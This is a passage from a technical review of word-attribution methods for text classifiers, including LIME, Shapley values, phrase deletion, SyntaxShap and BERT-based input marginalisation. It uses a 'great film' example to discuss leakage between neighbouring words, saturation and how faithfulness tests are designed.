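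On texts too long for older interaction methods, SPEX predicted the outputs for randomly masked inputs clearly better than LIME and Shapley values did. But its settings imply around 20,000 runs of the classifier for a text of 100 words, and Kang and colleagues admit that reading a list of interactions is slow. For "great film", the list would contain 0.25 for "great" and 0.20 for the pair, with nothing for "film" alone.

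### Which distortions more samples would cure

Four things can distort the scores: how interactions are divided between words, unreliable model outputs on sentence fragments, saturated probabilities, and noise from too few samples. Taking more samples removes only the noise.

"Film" shows the difference between sampling noise and the way Shapley values divide interactions. When software estimates the word's Shapley value from random orders, each order gives either 0.20 or 0. The typical error of the average is 0.10 divided by the square root of the number of orders, which is 0.02 after 25 orders and 0.002 after 2,500. More orders make the estimate more precise, but it settles at 0.10 rather than 0.

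Noise can still be a serious problem at the sample sizes people use. In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) tested LIME with three language models on three collections of text. They explained the same texts with between 1,000 and 7,000 samples and compared the results with those from LIME's default of 5,000. Average similarity was 82 and 84 percent on two collections but only 71.5 percent on film reviews. On the reviews, small changes in the number of samples made a large difference below about 4,000, and adding more samples helped less as the number grew. Burger and colleagues also argue that an earlier study exaggerated LIME's instability by using only 500 samples.

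They don't identify the cause of the instability, but it is probably random sampling, because neither the text nor the classifier changed. *Green LIME* (2025) attributes differences between repeated runs to the random draws and notes that larger samples take more time and energy. Fixing the starting point of the random number generator makes the result repeatable but no more accurate, because the software repeats the same draws.

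Theory gives little practical guidance on how many samples are enough. The guarantee in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* requires a sample count that grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and, with the default ν, includes a factor of e¹⁶⁰, which is far more than anyone could run. LIME did much better in the paper's experiments than the guarantee suggests, and 100 runs with default settings on a Yelp review of 35 distinct words gave scores close to the theoretical ones.

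Taking more samples cannot make the classifier's outputs on fragments reliable, because the new samples are fragments too. If the classifier gives "great" 0.75 merely because one-word texts are unusual, it will give 0.75 every time. *GLIME* (2023) found a related problem. LIME picked different top features depending on the value used to replace a removed feature, even with more than 2,000 samples. The overlap between the lists (shared features divided by all features in either list) stayed below 0.7. Some later variants therefore use a language model to fill the gaps, and *LIME-LLM* (2026) replaces the broken texts with fluent ones.

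Deleting many words at once helps with saturation, which happens when the probability is already so close to 1 that another positive word can hardly raise it. Suppose a review has three strong words that each add 2.20 in log-odds. Starting from 0.50, the probability rises to 0.90, then 0.988, then 0.999. Leave-one-out gives each word only about 0.01, but the Shapley value is 0.17 for each, because it includes orders in which the word is added before the other two.

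Saturation alone cannot give importance to a word that never changes the output. A neutral word in that review adds nothing in any order, so it scores 0. Saturation does harm indirectly, because measuring in probabilities can create extra interactions that the method must also divide among the words. Very low scores for strong words also make it easier for noise to rank a neutral word above them. Fitting log-odds or raw scores instead of probabilities removes this distortion, regardless of the number of samples. LIME uses probabilities by default, whereas Kang and colleagues use the raw score of the positive class for sentiment.

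Despite these distortions, LIME can be good at picking out a set of influential words. Hase and colleagues used the 500 shortest test sentences from a two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, so that they could try every allowed set of words. Hiding the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the probability of the predicted class by 52.4 percentage points on average, compared with 56.3 for the best possible sets. LIME used 996 runs of the classifier per sentence. The result is weaker evidence about individual scores, because a set can contain "great" and still include an unnecessary "film". The test also hides words, so it depends on the classifier's outputs for incomplete sentences.

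### What LIME computes on an attention model

Most current language models use attention, which lets a network give some words more influence than others. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) worked out what LIME's scores mean for a small attention-based classifier with a single layer and several attention heads that work in parallel.

Each head gives every word an attention weight, and these weights add up to 1. It also computes a value for each word from the word itself and its position. The head multiplies each value by its attention weight and adds up the results. A final linear layer turns each head's sum into a number, and the network averages these numbers. The network classifies the text as positive if the average is above 0.

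The version of LIME in this analysis replaces deleted words with a placeholder that stands for an unknown word. With many samples and a large ν, the score for word j approaches

βⱼ = 3 × (average output when word j is present − the mean of the same average over all words)

Appearing in texts with a high output is therefore not enough to give a word a high score. Both "great" and "soup" appear in many such texts, and the subtraction removes what every word has in common.

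Lopardo and colleagues then expressed this in terms of the network's own parameters. For a long text in which all words are different, they proved that approximately

βⱼ = 1.5 × (contribution of word j − contribution of the placeholder in its position)

A contribution is the attention weight multiplied by the value, after the final layer and averaged over the heads. The placeholder's attention weight is the one it would have in a text of only placeholders. The formula closely matched five default runs of LIME on a negative review with 71 distinct words, even though some words occurred more than once.

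A neutral word scores close to 0 only if its contribution is similar to that of the placeholder. If the placeholder contributes slightly negative sentiment, every neutral word in the text gets a positive score. Taking more samples brings LIME closer to the formula but doesn't remove this error. Lopardo and colleagues therefore call for a careful choice of placeholder.

The analysis is less useful for explaining leakage between neighbouring words. In this network, a word's value does not depend on the words around it, so the network cannot represent "not great" as a phrase with its own meaning. Words influence each other only through how attention is divided among them. Larger language models have many layers and can build phrase meanings, and Lopardo and colleagues caution that their result may not extend to such models.

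### Uninformative words in explanations of real classifiers

Some seemingly irrelevant words get high scores because the classifier does rely on them. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94 percent accuracy. In one post, LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had very probably learned the word as a sign of that class, so the explanation revealed a fault in the data.

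*NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026) gives a similar reason for high LIME scores on adverbs such as "really" and "extremely". These words often occur with insults in the training data, so a classifier may wrongly treat them as evidence of toxicity. The explanation is plausible, but the review presents it only as a possibility and does not test whether a particular classifier uses the adverbs. An interaction between "really" and an insult could also produce a high score.

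People who build tools on LIME sometimes filter out these neutral words. *Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue* (2026) describes a system that uses LIME to find offensive words in programmers' comments and then replaces them. It runs LIME on 500 altered copies of each comment, takes the five most important words and discards any that score below 0.5, partly to avoid replacing polite words. Without a threshold, LIME could still return five words for a longer comment with only one insult. But a high threshold can also remove the right words. In "great film", a threshold of 0.5 would drop "great" at 0.35 along with "film" at 0.10.

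In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether a hospital stay was longer than the median. They then collected LIME's ten highest-scoring tokens (words, parts of words or symbols) from each of 20 summaries. The most frequent of these 200 tokens included underscores, numbers, "no", "and" and "Your". After they filtered out function words and symbols, the list contained more informative terms such as "pain", "blood" and "ureteral".

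This count shows that uninformative tokens reach the top of LIME's lists, but not why. "And" probably occurs in every summary, so it can appear in all 20 lists, whereas a rarer medical term has fewer chances. Some of the tokens may not be neutral. "No" changes the meaning of a symptom, and "Your" could mark a section of advice to the patient that is related to the length of stay. Miok and colleagues did not test whether the classifier relied on these tokens.

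They deleted the ten tokens one by one in order of importance. The probability dropped sharply after the first one or two and changed little after the third or fourth, so the lower half of a top-ten list may help very little in explaining the prediction. This evidence is suggestive at best, since it comes from only 20 summaries and deletion was the test. Words that support each other could also look unimportant once the probability has fallen.

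To demonstrate broken inputs, Miok and colleagues wrote a short artificial note about a woman with diabetes, kidney disease and chest pain, and used LIME to make 500 altered copies. The classifier gave 86 of them (17.2 percent) a probability above 0.75 for a long stay. One copy ending in "Labs: CK-. : for nitroglycerin" still received 0.778.

The example shows how strange LIME's inputs can look, but it is weak evidence that the outputs are wrong. Miok and colleagues do not report the probability for the intact note. If it was around 0.8, a copy that still mentions diabetes, chronic disease and pain could reasonably get 0.778. The intact note may itself be off-distribution, since it describes a patient with heart symptoms and the classifier was trained only on patients with kidney stones.

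## Removing whole phrases: leakage in a study of financial sentences

Leakage appears even when a method removes only one word at a time, rather than several at once as window averaging and LIME do. In *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers*, Buckmann and Hill (2024) noticed this in explanations of financial news sentences and tried deleting whole grammatical units instead.

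### Measuring importance as a distance

Their main aim was to show that a small language model on a user's own computer can classify sentences as well as GPT-4. The classifier they explained works like this:

1. Put the sentence into a prompt that asks whether its sentiment is positive, negative or neutral.
2. Run the prompt through Llama 2 7B, a small open model. Ignore its answer and keep its embedding, the 4,096 numbers it computes just before choosing the next word.
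3. Compress the embedding to ten numbers that capture most of the variation between sentences.
4. Classify the sentence from those ten numbers with penalised logistic regression.

Logistic regression multiplies each number by a fitted weight and adds up the results. With two classes, e for the embedding and a for the list of weights, it gives

log-odds = a₀ + a·e

The penalty keeps the weights small, which helps when there are few training examples. With only 30 labelled sentences, the classifier matched GPT-4's accuracy of about 82 percent on this task.

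The classifier is undecided on the decision surface, the set of embeddings where the log-odds are 0. An embedding's distance from this surface is its log-odds divided by the length of a. Buckmann and Hill delete one word, compute the new embedding and use the drop in distance as the word's score. The length of a is the same for every sentence, so with two classes the score is the leave-one-out drop in log-odds divided by a constant. In "great film", this method would give "film" 63 percent as much importance as "great".

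Buckmann and Hill also rescale the scores within each sentence to a standard deviation of 1. This preserves the ratio between two words' scores, but it makes scores from different sentences hard to compare. If no word in a sentence matters much, rescaling makes small fluctuations look large.

### Leakage without multiple removal

The two authors took 15 positive and 15 negative sentences from a public collection of financial news and independently marked the sentiment of words and phrases. The words the classifier found important mostly matched the ones they had marked. In one sentence, they thought the classifier had done better, because it gave negative importance to "compared", which they had missed.

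They also found three faults. Words they had marked as unimportant had scores scattered around zero, and some scores near the ends of sentences were odd. Words in the same phrase as an important word also sometimes got extra importance, which they call "leakage".

Buckmann and Hill think that all three faults probably come from ungrammatical deletions. If removing "soup" from "we had great soup on Monday" leaves a sentence that the language model handles badly, the embedding can change for reasons unrelated to sentiment. Averaging over windows cannot be the cause, because each score comes from a single deletion. An unlucky choice of training sentences probably isn't the cause either, since the scores of important words varied little between classifiers trained on different sets of 30 sentences.

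That is plausible, but interactions between words could produce the same leakage. One of the study's positive sentences begins "The diluted loss per share narrowed", which is good news only because what narrowed was a loss. Deleting "loss" breaks the grammar and also removes the reason "narrowed" is favourable, so we can't tell from the drop in the score which explanation is right.

Deleting a single word sometimes leaves a sentence grammatical. For example, removing "operating" from "Operating profit rose" leaves "Profit rose". If "operating" still scored highly, bad grammar would be a poor explanation for its score. Buckmann and Hill did not analyse such words separately, so their diagnosis remains untested.

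### Deleting whole grammatical units

Their remedy uses the constituency parser in Stanza, a software package, to divide each sentence into nested phrases, such as a noun phrase inside a longer verb phrase. A simple algorithm then deletes whole phrases so that the remaining text is grammatical, though not necessarily sensible.

Another sentence in the study is "Net sales fell by 5 % from the previous accounting period". Deleting "by" alone leaves a broken sentence, but deleting "by 5 %" leaves a grammatical one. "Fell" is harder to remove because the sentence has no verb without it, and deleting the whole verb phrase leaves only "Net sales". A method that requires grammatical remainders may therefore be unable to test the most important word alone.

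Buckmann and Hill measured the improvement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists rank the same items identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The correlation between the classifier's scores and the first annotator's marks was 0.31 for single words and 0.66 for phrases. However, the phrase scores varied about 30 percent more than the single-word scores between classifiers trained on different samples.

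### Why 0.66 is weaker evidence than it looks

Thirty sentences is a small sample, and the reported correlations use the marks of only one annotator, who was also an author of the study. Buckmann and Hill present the result as a brief side investigation and do not discuss it further, because they had trouble deciding which phrases should have a score other than zero. Some deletions left nonsense, while others left a sensible sentence that had a sentiment but was no longer about the original topic.

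There is also a problem with comparing the two numbers at all. An annotator marks most words in a sentence as unimportant, which puts them in a large tie, whereas the classifier gives nearly every word a slightly different score. Even an explanation that ranks all the marked words first cannot then reach a correlation of 1. If the annotator marks k of n units equally strongly and gives the rest zero, the highest possible value is

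√(3k(n − k) / (n² − 1))

For a sentence of 20 words with two marked, the maximum correlation is 0.52. If the same sentence is divided into six phrases, the maximum is 0.83 when the marked words are in different phrases and 0.65 when they share one. The correlation can therefore rise considerably just because there are fewer units to rank. The real maximum in the study depends on how finely the annotators graded their marks, but having fewer units probably accounts for some of the increase.

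Merging words also hides leakage inside a phrase. As a single unit, "great film" correctly scores 0.45, and an annotator would call the phrase positive. "Film" no longer gets its own score, so its suspicious score disappears.

A fairer comparison would add up the single-word scores within each phrase and correlate those sums with the same phrase marks. If this correlation also reached about 0.66, the improvement would come from using larger units, but if it stayed near 0.31, the improvement would come from grammatical deletion. Either way, agreement with an annotator measures plausibility, and the phrase scores could still be unfaithful to the classifier.

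### Scoring sentences

Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, made this kind of comparison with whole sentences. They calculated Shapley values for sentences directly, by removing whole sentences, and indirectly, by removing single tokens and adding up their scores. They tested four language models on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles, for a total of 12 combinations.

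One test compared two copies of the same model, trained from different random starting weights. Since the two copies made nearly the same predictions, a robust explanation should highlight the same parts of the text for both. The top quarter of sentences overlapped more than the top quarter of tokens in eight of the 12 combinations. The four exceptions were all on the Wikipedia articles, where tokens overlapped more for every model. The indirect sentence scores followed a very similar pattern, so most of the difference seems to come from grouping the scores rather than from removing complete sentences.

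The overlap measure is also coarse when a text has few sentences. In a review of four sentences, the top quarter is one sentence, so the overlap is either complete or zero.

Removing complete sentences did reduce sampling noise. When Zafar and colleagues explained the same prediction ten times, the direct sentence scores agreed with each other more than the token scores did in all 12 combinations, though the indirect scores were often less consistent than the token scores. Much of the improvement in the direct scores comes from having fewer units to remove. Their settings allowed a little over 2,048 combinations of units per text. A review of ten sentences has only 1,024 possible combinations, so the software can try every one without random sampling, but a review of 200 words has far too many to try them all.

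Zafar and colleagues also asked people to label texts with the top tokens highlighted, the top sentences highlighted or no highlighting. On film reviews, accuracy was 80 percent with tokens, 84 percent with sentences and 87 percent with no highlighting. On the harder Wikipedia task, it was 61, 65 and 62 percent. They describe sentence highlighting as significantly better, but neither difference in accuracy between sentences and tokens met their corrected threshold of 0.017. The p-values were 0.03 and 0.10.

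Researchers still score whole sentences in long texts. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts LIME to remove sentences, on the grounds that removing tokens severely damages the syntax. But a short review may be only one sentence long, and that sentence's score then gives no information beyond the prediction.

### Using syntax but keeping word scores

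A parser can also guide which words to remove while each word keeps its own score. *SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) does this with a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it modifies. In "great film", "great" modifies "film", so "film" is at the top of the tree and "great" is one level below.

An ordinary Shapley value considers every combination of the other words. SyntaxShap allows a combination to include words from one level of the tree only if it includes all the words from the levels above. To score a word, it averages the change from adding that word to each allowed combination that has no words from deeper levels.

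The method explains a language model's next-word predictions, but the same rule works for the invented classifier. "Film" can only be added to the empty text, which doesn't change the output, so it scores 0. "Great" can be added to either the empty text or "film", so it keeps its Shapley value of 0.35.

"Film" scores 0 only because of its place in the tree, so this method does not reliably prevent leakage. In "the film was great", a parser may put "film" and "great" side by side below "was". Suppose that "the" and "was" have no effect on the classifier. Adding "film" to the empty text, "was" or "was great" then raises the output by 0, 0 and 0.20 respectively. Its score rises to about 0.07, although the classifier treats the two opinion words and their noun exactly as before. The scores also may not add up to the change in the output. For "great film" they total 0.35, and the remaining 0.10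 is not assigned to any word.

Amara and colleagues tested SyntaxShap by keeping the highest-scoring half of each sentence's words and measuring how much the probabilities of the ten most likely next words changed, with a smaller change being better. With Mistral 7B, one of the two versions of SyntaxShap did best on each of three datasets. With the older GPT-2, leave-one-out beat both versions on all three, for example with a change of 0.257 against 0.350 on a collection of general statements. The Mistral result also calls for some caution, because leave-one-out did worse there than random scores. That could reflect a weakness of leave-one-out or a problem with judging explanations on sentences missing half their words.

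SyntaxShap also depends on a correct parse. Amara and colleagues recommend it only for English sentences without complicated grammar, which rules out many online reviews.

Zhou and colleagues' PR-LIME (2025) is a version of LIME that masks phrases instead of random words. *LIME-LLM* criticises both phrase masking and syntactic constraints because they typically need additional linguistic tools and still delete parts of the text. Even when the remaining text is grammatical, it can be as unfamiliar to a classifier as ungrammatical text. For example, a classifier trained on full financial reports may never have seen "Net sales fell" as a complete sentence.

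### What a phrase score cannot tell

A phrase score does not show which word in the phrase mattered. A score of 0.45 for "great film" could come from a classifier that uses only "great", one that needs both words, or one that learned "film" as a sign of favourable reviewers. Only the last has picked up an accidental pattern in its training data, so it calls for a very different response from the first. LIME exposed such a pattern in newsgroup posts by highlighting "Posting" as a separate word. A score for the whole line would have made the pattern harder to find.

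One compromise is to score large units first and then divide only the important ones. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents a procedure called MExGen, which scores sentences and then splits a few of them into phrases or words. MExGen is designed for summaries and answers generated from long texts, where scoring every word would take too many runs of the model.

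This finds the relevant passage with little computation, but leakage returns when the method removes single words. For "great film", the scores are again 0.45 and 0.20. Starting from phrases limits where leakage can occur, but it doesn't show how to divide an interaction between words. A phrase's score can also include interactions with words outside it, such as "not", which is why some methods average phrase scores over changed contexts.

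Another option is to let users group the words themselves. *CafGa* (2025) describes a tool for doing this, and participants in its user study found the resulting explanations more useful than those from MExGen or SHAP's Partition explainer. This preference is evidence only that the explanations are plausible, since people may well prefer groups that match how they read.

### Leakage in the reader's mind

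Even if every word's score were right, readers might misjudge how important a word was to the model. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of this with 100 online participants and 150 sentences from Wikipedia. The researchers told participants that a model was deciding whether each sentence stated a fact. Coloured highlighting showed the importance of every word, and participants rated how important one randomly chosen word per sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

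For 64 of the participants, the colours were random. This part of the experiment is the most useful for studying leakage because no classifier produced the scores. If the colour of "New" changes how important "York" seems, the effect must come from the reader.

Jacovi and colleagues fitted a statistical model that accounted for the rated word's own colour, its length and several other features. Neighbouring words still affected how important the rated word seemed, and the direction of the effect depended on whether the two words formed a familiar phrase. When they did, a strongly coloured word on the left made a moderately coloured word seem more important. A strongly coloured but unrelated neighbour on either side made the rated word seem less important.

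The other 36 participants saw Shapley values from a real language model. Neighbouring words also influenced their ratings, but here the effects within phrases came from the word on the right. Jacovi and colleagues suspect this difference arises because the Shapley values of neighbouring words depend on each other, whereas random colours do not.

The neighbour effects were much smaller than the effect of the word's own colour. In the experiment with random colours, the test statistic was 581 for the word's own colour and at most 1.5 for any neighbour effect, and two of the three significant neighbour effects had p-values just below 0.05. Jacovi and colleagues call the study a proof of existence for one setting, and it did not involve sentiment. Its results don't settle whether "great" would make "film" seem more or less important, which could depend on whether readers treat "great film" as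 a fixed phrase like "New York" or as two separate words.

Correcting the scores would not remove this influence, because it also appeared with random colours. Giving a whole phrase one colour would avoid comparisons between the words inside it, though a strongly coloured phrase might still affect how readers judge the phrase next to it. Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should keep using word-by-word colouring, but they did not test a phrase-level display.

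## Replacing removed words with likely ones: input marginalisation and its failed test

Deleting whole phrases keeps a sentence grammatical, but single words no longer get their own scores. Two later methods try to keep the word scores by replacing the removed word with other plausible words, then comparing the original prediction with the average prediction for the filled sentences. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) introduced input marginalisation, and *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) introduced OLM, named after occlusion and language modeling.

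### Why they wanted to avoid gaps

Both groups argued that a sentence with a gap is an off-distribution input, but they expected it to cause different problems. Kim and colleagues pointed out that neural networks tend to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs, so removing even an unimportant word can lower the output and make the word look important. Their classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding symbol lowered the probability to 0.890. That is a drop of 1.75 in log-odds, nearly as large as the drop from removing "film" in "great film". Replacing the comma with the word "a" lowered the probability only to 0.977.

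Harbecke and Alt imagined a classifier that treats bad grammar as a sign of negative sentiment. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece" as positive, but labels "It's a" as negative because the sentence is incomplete. Deleting almost any word, even a neutral one, from a positive text would greatly lower the positive score, while deletions from a negative text would change very little. Their argument implies that neutral words will be highlighted mainly in positive texts, whereas Kim and colleagues' argument implies that this will happen in both classes.

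### The two formulas

Both methods hide one word and use BERT, a language model trained to guess hidden words, to estimate how likely every possible word is in that position. With q(v) for BERT's probability of the word v, the average output is

p̄ = Σᵥ q(v) × p(y | x with v in place of wᵢ)

Harbecke and Alt subtract this average from the original probability:

importance(wᵢ) = p(y | x) − p̄

Kim and colleagues also average the probabilities, but then convert both numbers to log-odds. With p for the original probability p(y | x), their score is

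importance(wᵢ) = log₂[p / (1 − p)] − log₂[p̄ / (1 − p̄)]

The original word stays among the candidates in both formulas, so part of the average usually comes from the unchanged sentence.

Averaging over replacements takes many more runs of the classifier than leave-one-out, which needs only one per word. Trying every replacement would take one run for each of the 30,522 entries in BERT's vocabulary, and this would have to be repeated for each word in the text. Kim and colleagues skip candidates with a probability below 1 in 100,000, which leaves 791 per position on average. Harbecke and Alt draw 100 candidates at random according to BERT's probabilities.

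### "Great film" with replacements

Suppose that BERT suggests the following words for the two positions in "great film". These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones.

| Hidden word | Replacement | Chance | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "film" | "movie" | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| "film" | "story" | 0.4 | 0.94 |
| "great" | "great" | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| "great" | "good" | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| "great" | "bad" | 0.2 | 0.10 |

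The average for "film" is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.94 = 0.946, so its score is 0.95 − 0.946 = 0.004, compared with 0.20 under deletion. The leakage disappears because "movie" and "story" resolve the ambiguity of "great" just as well as "film". The classifier still has the interaction between "great" and a noun, but now all the comparison texts contain a noun.

"Great" also loses importance, because BERT restores the word in half the cases and finds a near-synonym in another 30 percent. Its average is 0.475 + 0.27 + 0.02 = 0.765, so its score falls from 0.45 to 0.185. The contrast between the two words still improves, since "great" now scores about 46 times as high as "film" instead of a little over twice as high.

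However, the score now measures the advantage of "film" over the words that could have replaced it. If the classifier had learned that hostile reviewers write "movie", it might give "great movie" only 0.80. The score for "film" would then be 0.094, correctly showing that the classifier treats one neutral word as more positive than another. This works only if BERT gives "movie" a reasonable probability.

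### "Film" in real review sentences

Kim and colleagues had some direct evidence that input marginalisation gives neutral words lower scores. In 500 explanations of sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, words that annotators had rated neutral scored 0.053 on average, compared with 0.175 when the padding symbol replaced the removed words.

However, "film" and "movie" still scored 0.256 and 0.631 in two example sentences. After Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on review sentences, the scores fell to 0.007 and 0.321. A language model trained on reviews probably suggests better alternatives to "film", but two examples are weak evidence for this.

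Infilling can even make the problem worse. In a later thesis on OLM, Harbecke explained a classifier's prediction that "good film, but very glum" was positive, which had a probability of 0.98. Deletion gave nearly all the importance to "good". BERT's replacements for "film" included "looking", "news" and "idea". The probability of positive fell to 0.018 with "news" and to 0.001 with "idea".

Harbecke lists every replacement that came up at least twice in 100 draws. The average output over those replacements is about 0.41 for "film" and 0.74 for "good", which BERT often restored. With these averages, "film" would score about 0.57 and "good" only 0.24.

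Harbecke concludes that the strength of "good" depends on the noun after it. That may be right, but the classifier learned from film reviews, which are unlikely to contain "good morning, but very glum", another of BERT's versions. The thesis acknowledges that a language model can write correct sentences that make no sense for the task.

### Tests that favour the method they resemble

Harbecke and Alt showed that OLM gives different scores from deletion, with an average correlation of 0.52 on the Treebank, but they didn't try to show that its scores are more faithful. Kim and colleagues tried to show this for input marginalisation. They replaced a fifth of each text with words from BERT, starting with the most important word, and measured the area under the curve of the falling probability. A smaller area means that the method ranked influential words higher. Input marginalisation scored 0.497,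 compared with 0.528 for the padding symbol and 0.517 for the unknown-word symbol.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, reproduced this result but doubted the test, because it uses BERT to replace words just as input marginalisation does. They added ordinary leave-one-out with deletion, which Kim and colleagues had left out, and ran a second version of the test that deletes words. They also used e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Smaller numbers are better:

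| Texts and method | Test deletes words | Test replaces words with BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Treebank, input marginalisation | 0.473 | 0.492 |
| Treebank, leave-one-out | 0.424 | 0.507 |
| e-SNLI, input marginalisation | 0.391 | 0.282 |
| e-SNLI, leave-one-out | 0.251 | 0.333 |

Each method scores better on the test that changes the text the way it does. This is expected because the deletion test starts by deleting the top word and measuring the drop, which is how leave-one-out scores words. So neither column shows which method is more faithful.

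The same dependence appears with newer language models. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the top fifth of the words in a text and either deleted the rest or replaced it with words from other texts. They counted how often an explanation's words beat random sets of the same size. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, an explanation based on the model's attention weights won 86.4 percent of the time with deletion and 42.6 percent with replacement. On full-length film reviews, it won more often with replacement (91.8 percent) than with deletion (71.3 percent).

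### Retraining on texts without the important words

Pham and colleagues needed a test that wouldn't judge an old classifier on broken text. They used ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which removes the highest-scoring words from every training and test sentence and trains new classifiers on what is left. The new classifiers should do badly if the explanation found the most informative words. Classifiers trained on the full Treebank sentences had an accuracy of 92.6 percent. After removal, the average accuracy of five new classifiers was:

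| Share of words removed | Leave-one-out | Input marginalisation | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.6 | 76.2 | 89.2 |
| 20% | 68.9 | 70.1 | 87.8 |
| 30% | 67.9 | 66.5 | 85.6 |

Both methods clearly find informative words, and they perform about equally well. Only the difference at 10 percent was statistically significant (p = 0.037). Pham and colleagues found no significant difference in three more comparisons, in which BERT filled the gaps before retraining. One p-value this low among six comparisons could easily be due to chance.

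Retraining is also an imprecise test of how neutral words are ranked. Ten percent of a 20-word sentence is two words, so whether "film" ranks third or fifteenth hardly affects the result. And the test measures how useful the words are to a new classifier, which may not rely on the same words as the old one.

### Comparison with human highlights

Leave-one-out agreed better with human rationales overall than input marginalisation did. On the Treebank, its overlap with the marked words (shared words divided by all words in either set) was 0.276, compared with 0.238 for input marginalisation. It identified 61 percent of the marked words, compared with 52 percent for input marginalisation. Leave-one-out also scored higher on every measure on e-SNLI and on MultiRC, a question-answering task with passages of about 300 tokens.

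For highlighted neutral words, the most relevant measure is precision, the share of highlighted words that annotators had marked. Input marginalisation had higher precision on the Treebank, 51 percent against 48 percent. It also highlighted fewer words, 30 percent of each sentence instead of 40 percent. Together, these figures mean that roughly three unmarked words are highlighted in a 20-word sentence instead of four.

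The gap could be larger than this, because Pham and colleagues derived the Treebank rationales from ratings of whole phrases, as Carton and colleagues did. Some of the marked words that input marginalisation missed may be neutral words inside strongly rated phrases.

Agreement with annotators measures an explanation's plausibility. Basu and Chakraborty found no detectable correlation between such agreement and their own measure of faithfulness on e-SNLI, but their sample was too small to rule out a weak one.

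### Why predictable words score near zero

Pham and colleagues' main objection follows directly from the formula. Write q for BERT's probability of the original word, p for the original output and m for the average output over the other candidates. The OLM score is then

p − [q × p + (1 − q) × m] = (1 − q)(p − m)

For "great", q is 0.5 and m is 0.58, so the score is 0.5 × 0.37 = 0.185. When q is close to 1, the score is close to 0 no matter how much the classifier depends on the word.

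One of the Treebank sentences calls a film "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher". BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979, because hardly anything else comes before "stone" in such a sentence. Even if every alternative reduced the output to 0, "stepping" could score at most 0.021.

Predictable words are common. BERT's top prediction was the original word in 49 percent of positions on the Treebank, 60 percent on e-SNLI and 65 percent on MultiRC. In those cases, its average probability for the word was between 0.81 and 0.86. Pham and colleagues conclude that such words can score at most about 0.19.

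That limit applies to differences in probability, as in OLM, but not to the log-odds used in input marginalisation. Suppose p is 0.999, q is 0.81 and m is 0. The average output is 0.809, so the base-2 log-odds fall from 9.96 to 2.08, which gives a large score. A fairly predictable word can therefore score highly when the classifier is very confident, and its score approaches zero only as q gets much closer to 1.

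This weakens the evidence from Kim and colleagues that infilling handles neutral words better. On the Treebank, BERT's top prediction was correct for 49 percent of all words but only 41 percent of the words that annotators marked as important. Unmarked words are therefore easier to predict, and "film" may get a low score only because BERT predicted "film".

Pham and colleagues considered leaving the original word out of the average, which would give "great" a score of p − m = 0.37. But for a word like "stepping", the remaining candidates have almost no probability, so the method would again compare the sentence with implausible ones, which infilling was supposed to avoid.

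They also checked whether the scores change when the classifier does. They replaced the trained weights in its last layer with random ones, which should change a faithful explanation completely. On the Treebank, 71 percent of leave-one-out scores changed sign, compared with 62 percent for input marginalisation. On average, the size of the scores changed by 0.46 for leave-one-out and 0.31 for input marginalisation. In the sentence about director Sprecher, the scores for "stepping" and "stone" stayed near zero through three sets of random weights.

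The example is convincing because the formula predicts it. The averages are harder to interpret. With two classes, scores unrelated to the old ones should change sign about half the time, so 71 percent isn't obviously better than 62 percent. Input marginalisation also tends to give smaller scores, which leaves less room for them to change.

### Filling the gaps in LIME's samples

Pham and colleagues then tried the same idea on LIME, which deletes many words at once. They made 1,000 altered copies of each text and filled every gap with BERT's most likely word, since averaging over many candidates would have taken too long. (A more recent method, *LIME-LLM*, has an instructed large language model write the replacements.)

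This time infilling did better in the retraining test, where lower accuracy is better. With 10, 20 and 30 percent of the words removed, accuracy was 75.5, 75.3 and 77.5 percent for ordinary LIME and 74.0, 72.2 and 70.8 percent for LIME with BERT. Pham and colleagues also ran two versions of the test that filled the gaps before retraining, one with standard BERT and one with a BERT trained further on the review sentences. LIME with BERT did better in all three versions at all three removal levels, by 0.1 to 6.6 points.

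The largest gain is a little suspicious because ordinary LIME's accuracy rose from 75.3 to 77.5 percent when the test removed more words, and losing more information shouldn't make a classifier better. The new classifiers may have learned something from which words were missing. The other gains are mostly between 1.5 and 4 points, and they are consistent enough that a real benefit is likely.

Infilling helped LIME even though BERT had to replace several words at once, which Harbecke and Alt had warned could increase its errors. It probably helped because LIME's samples are so garbled that even poor replacements improve them.

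Filling in removed words with BERT did not improve LIME's agreement with human highlights. The overlap was 0.319 for ordinary LIME and 0.317 with BERT, while precision fell from 48 to 46 percent. Training BERT further on the review sentences made little difference. These results provide no evidence that infilling stopped LIME from highlighting neutral words.

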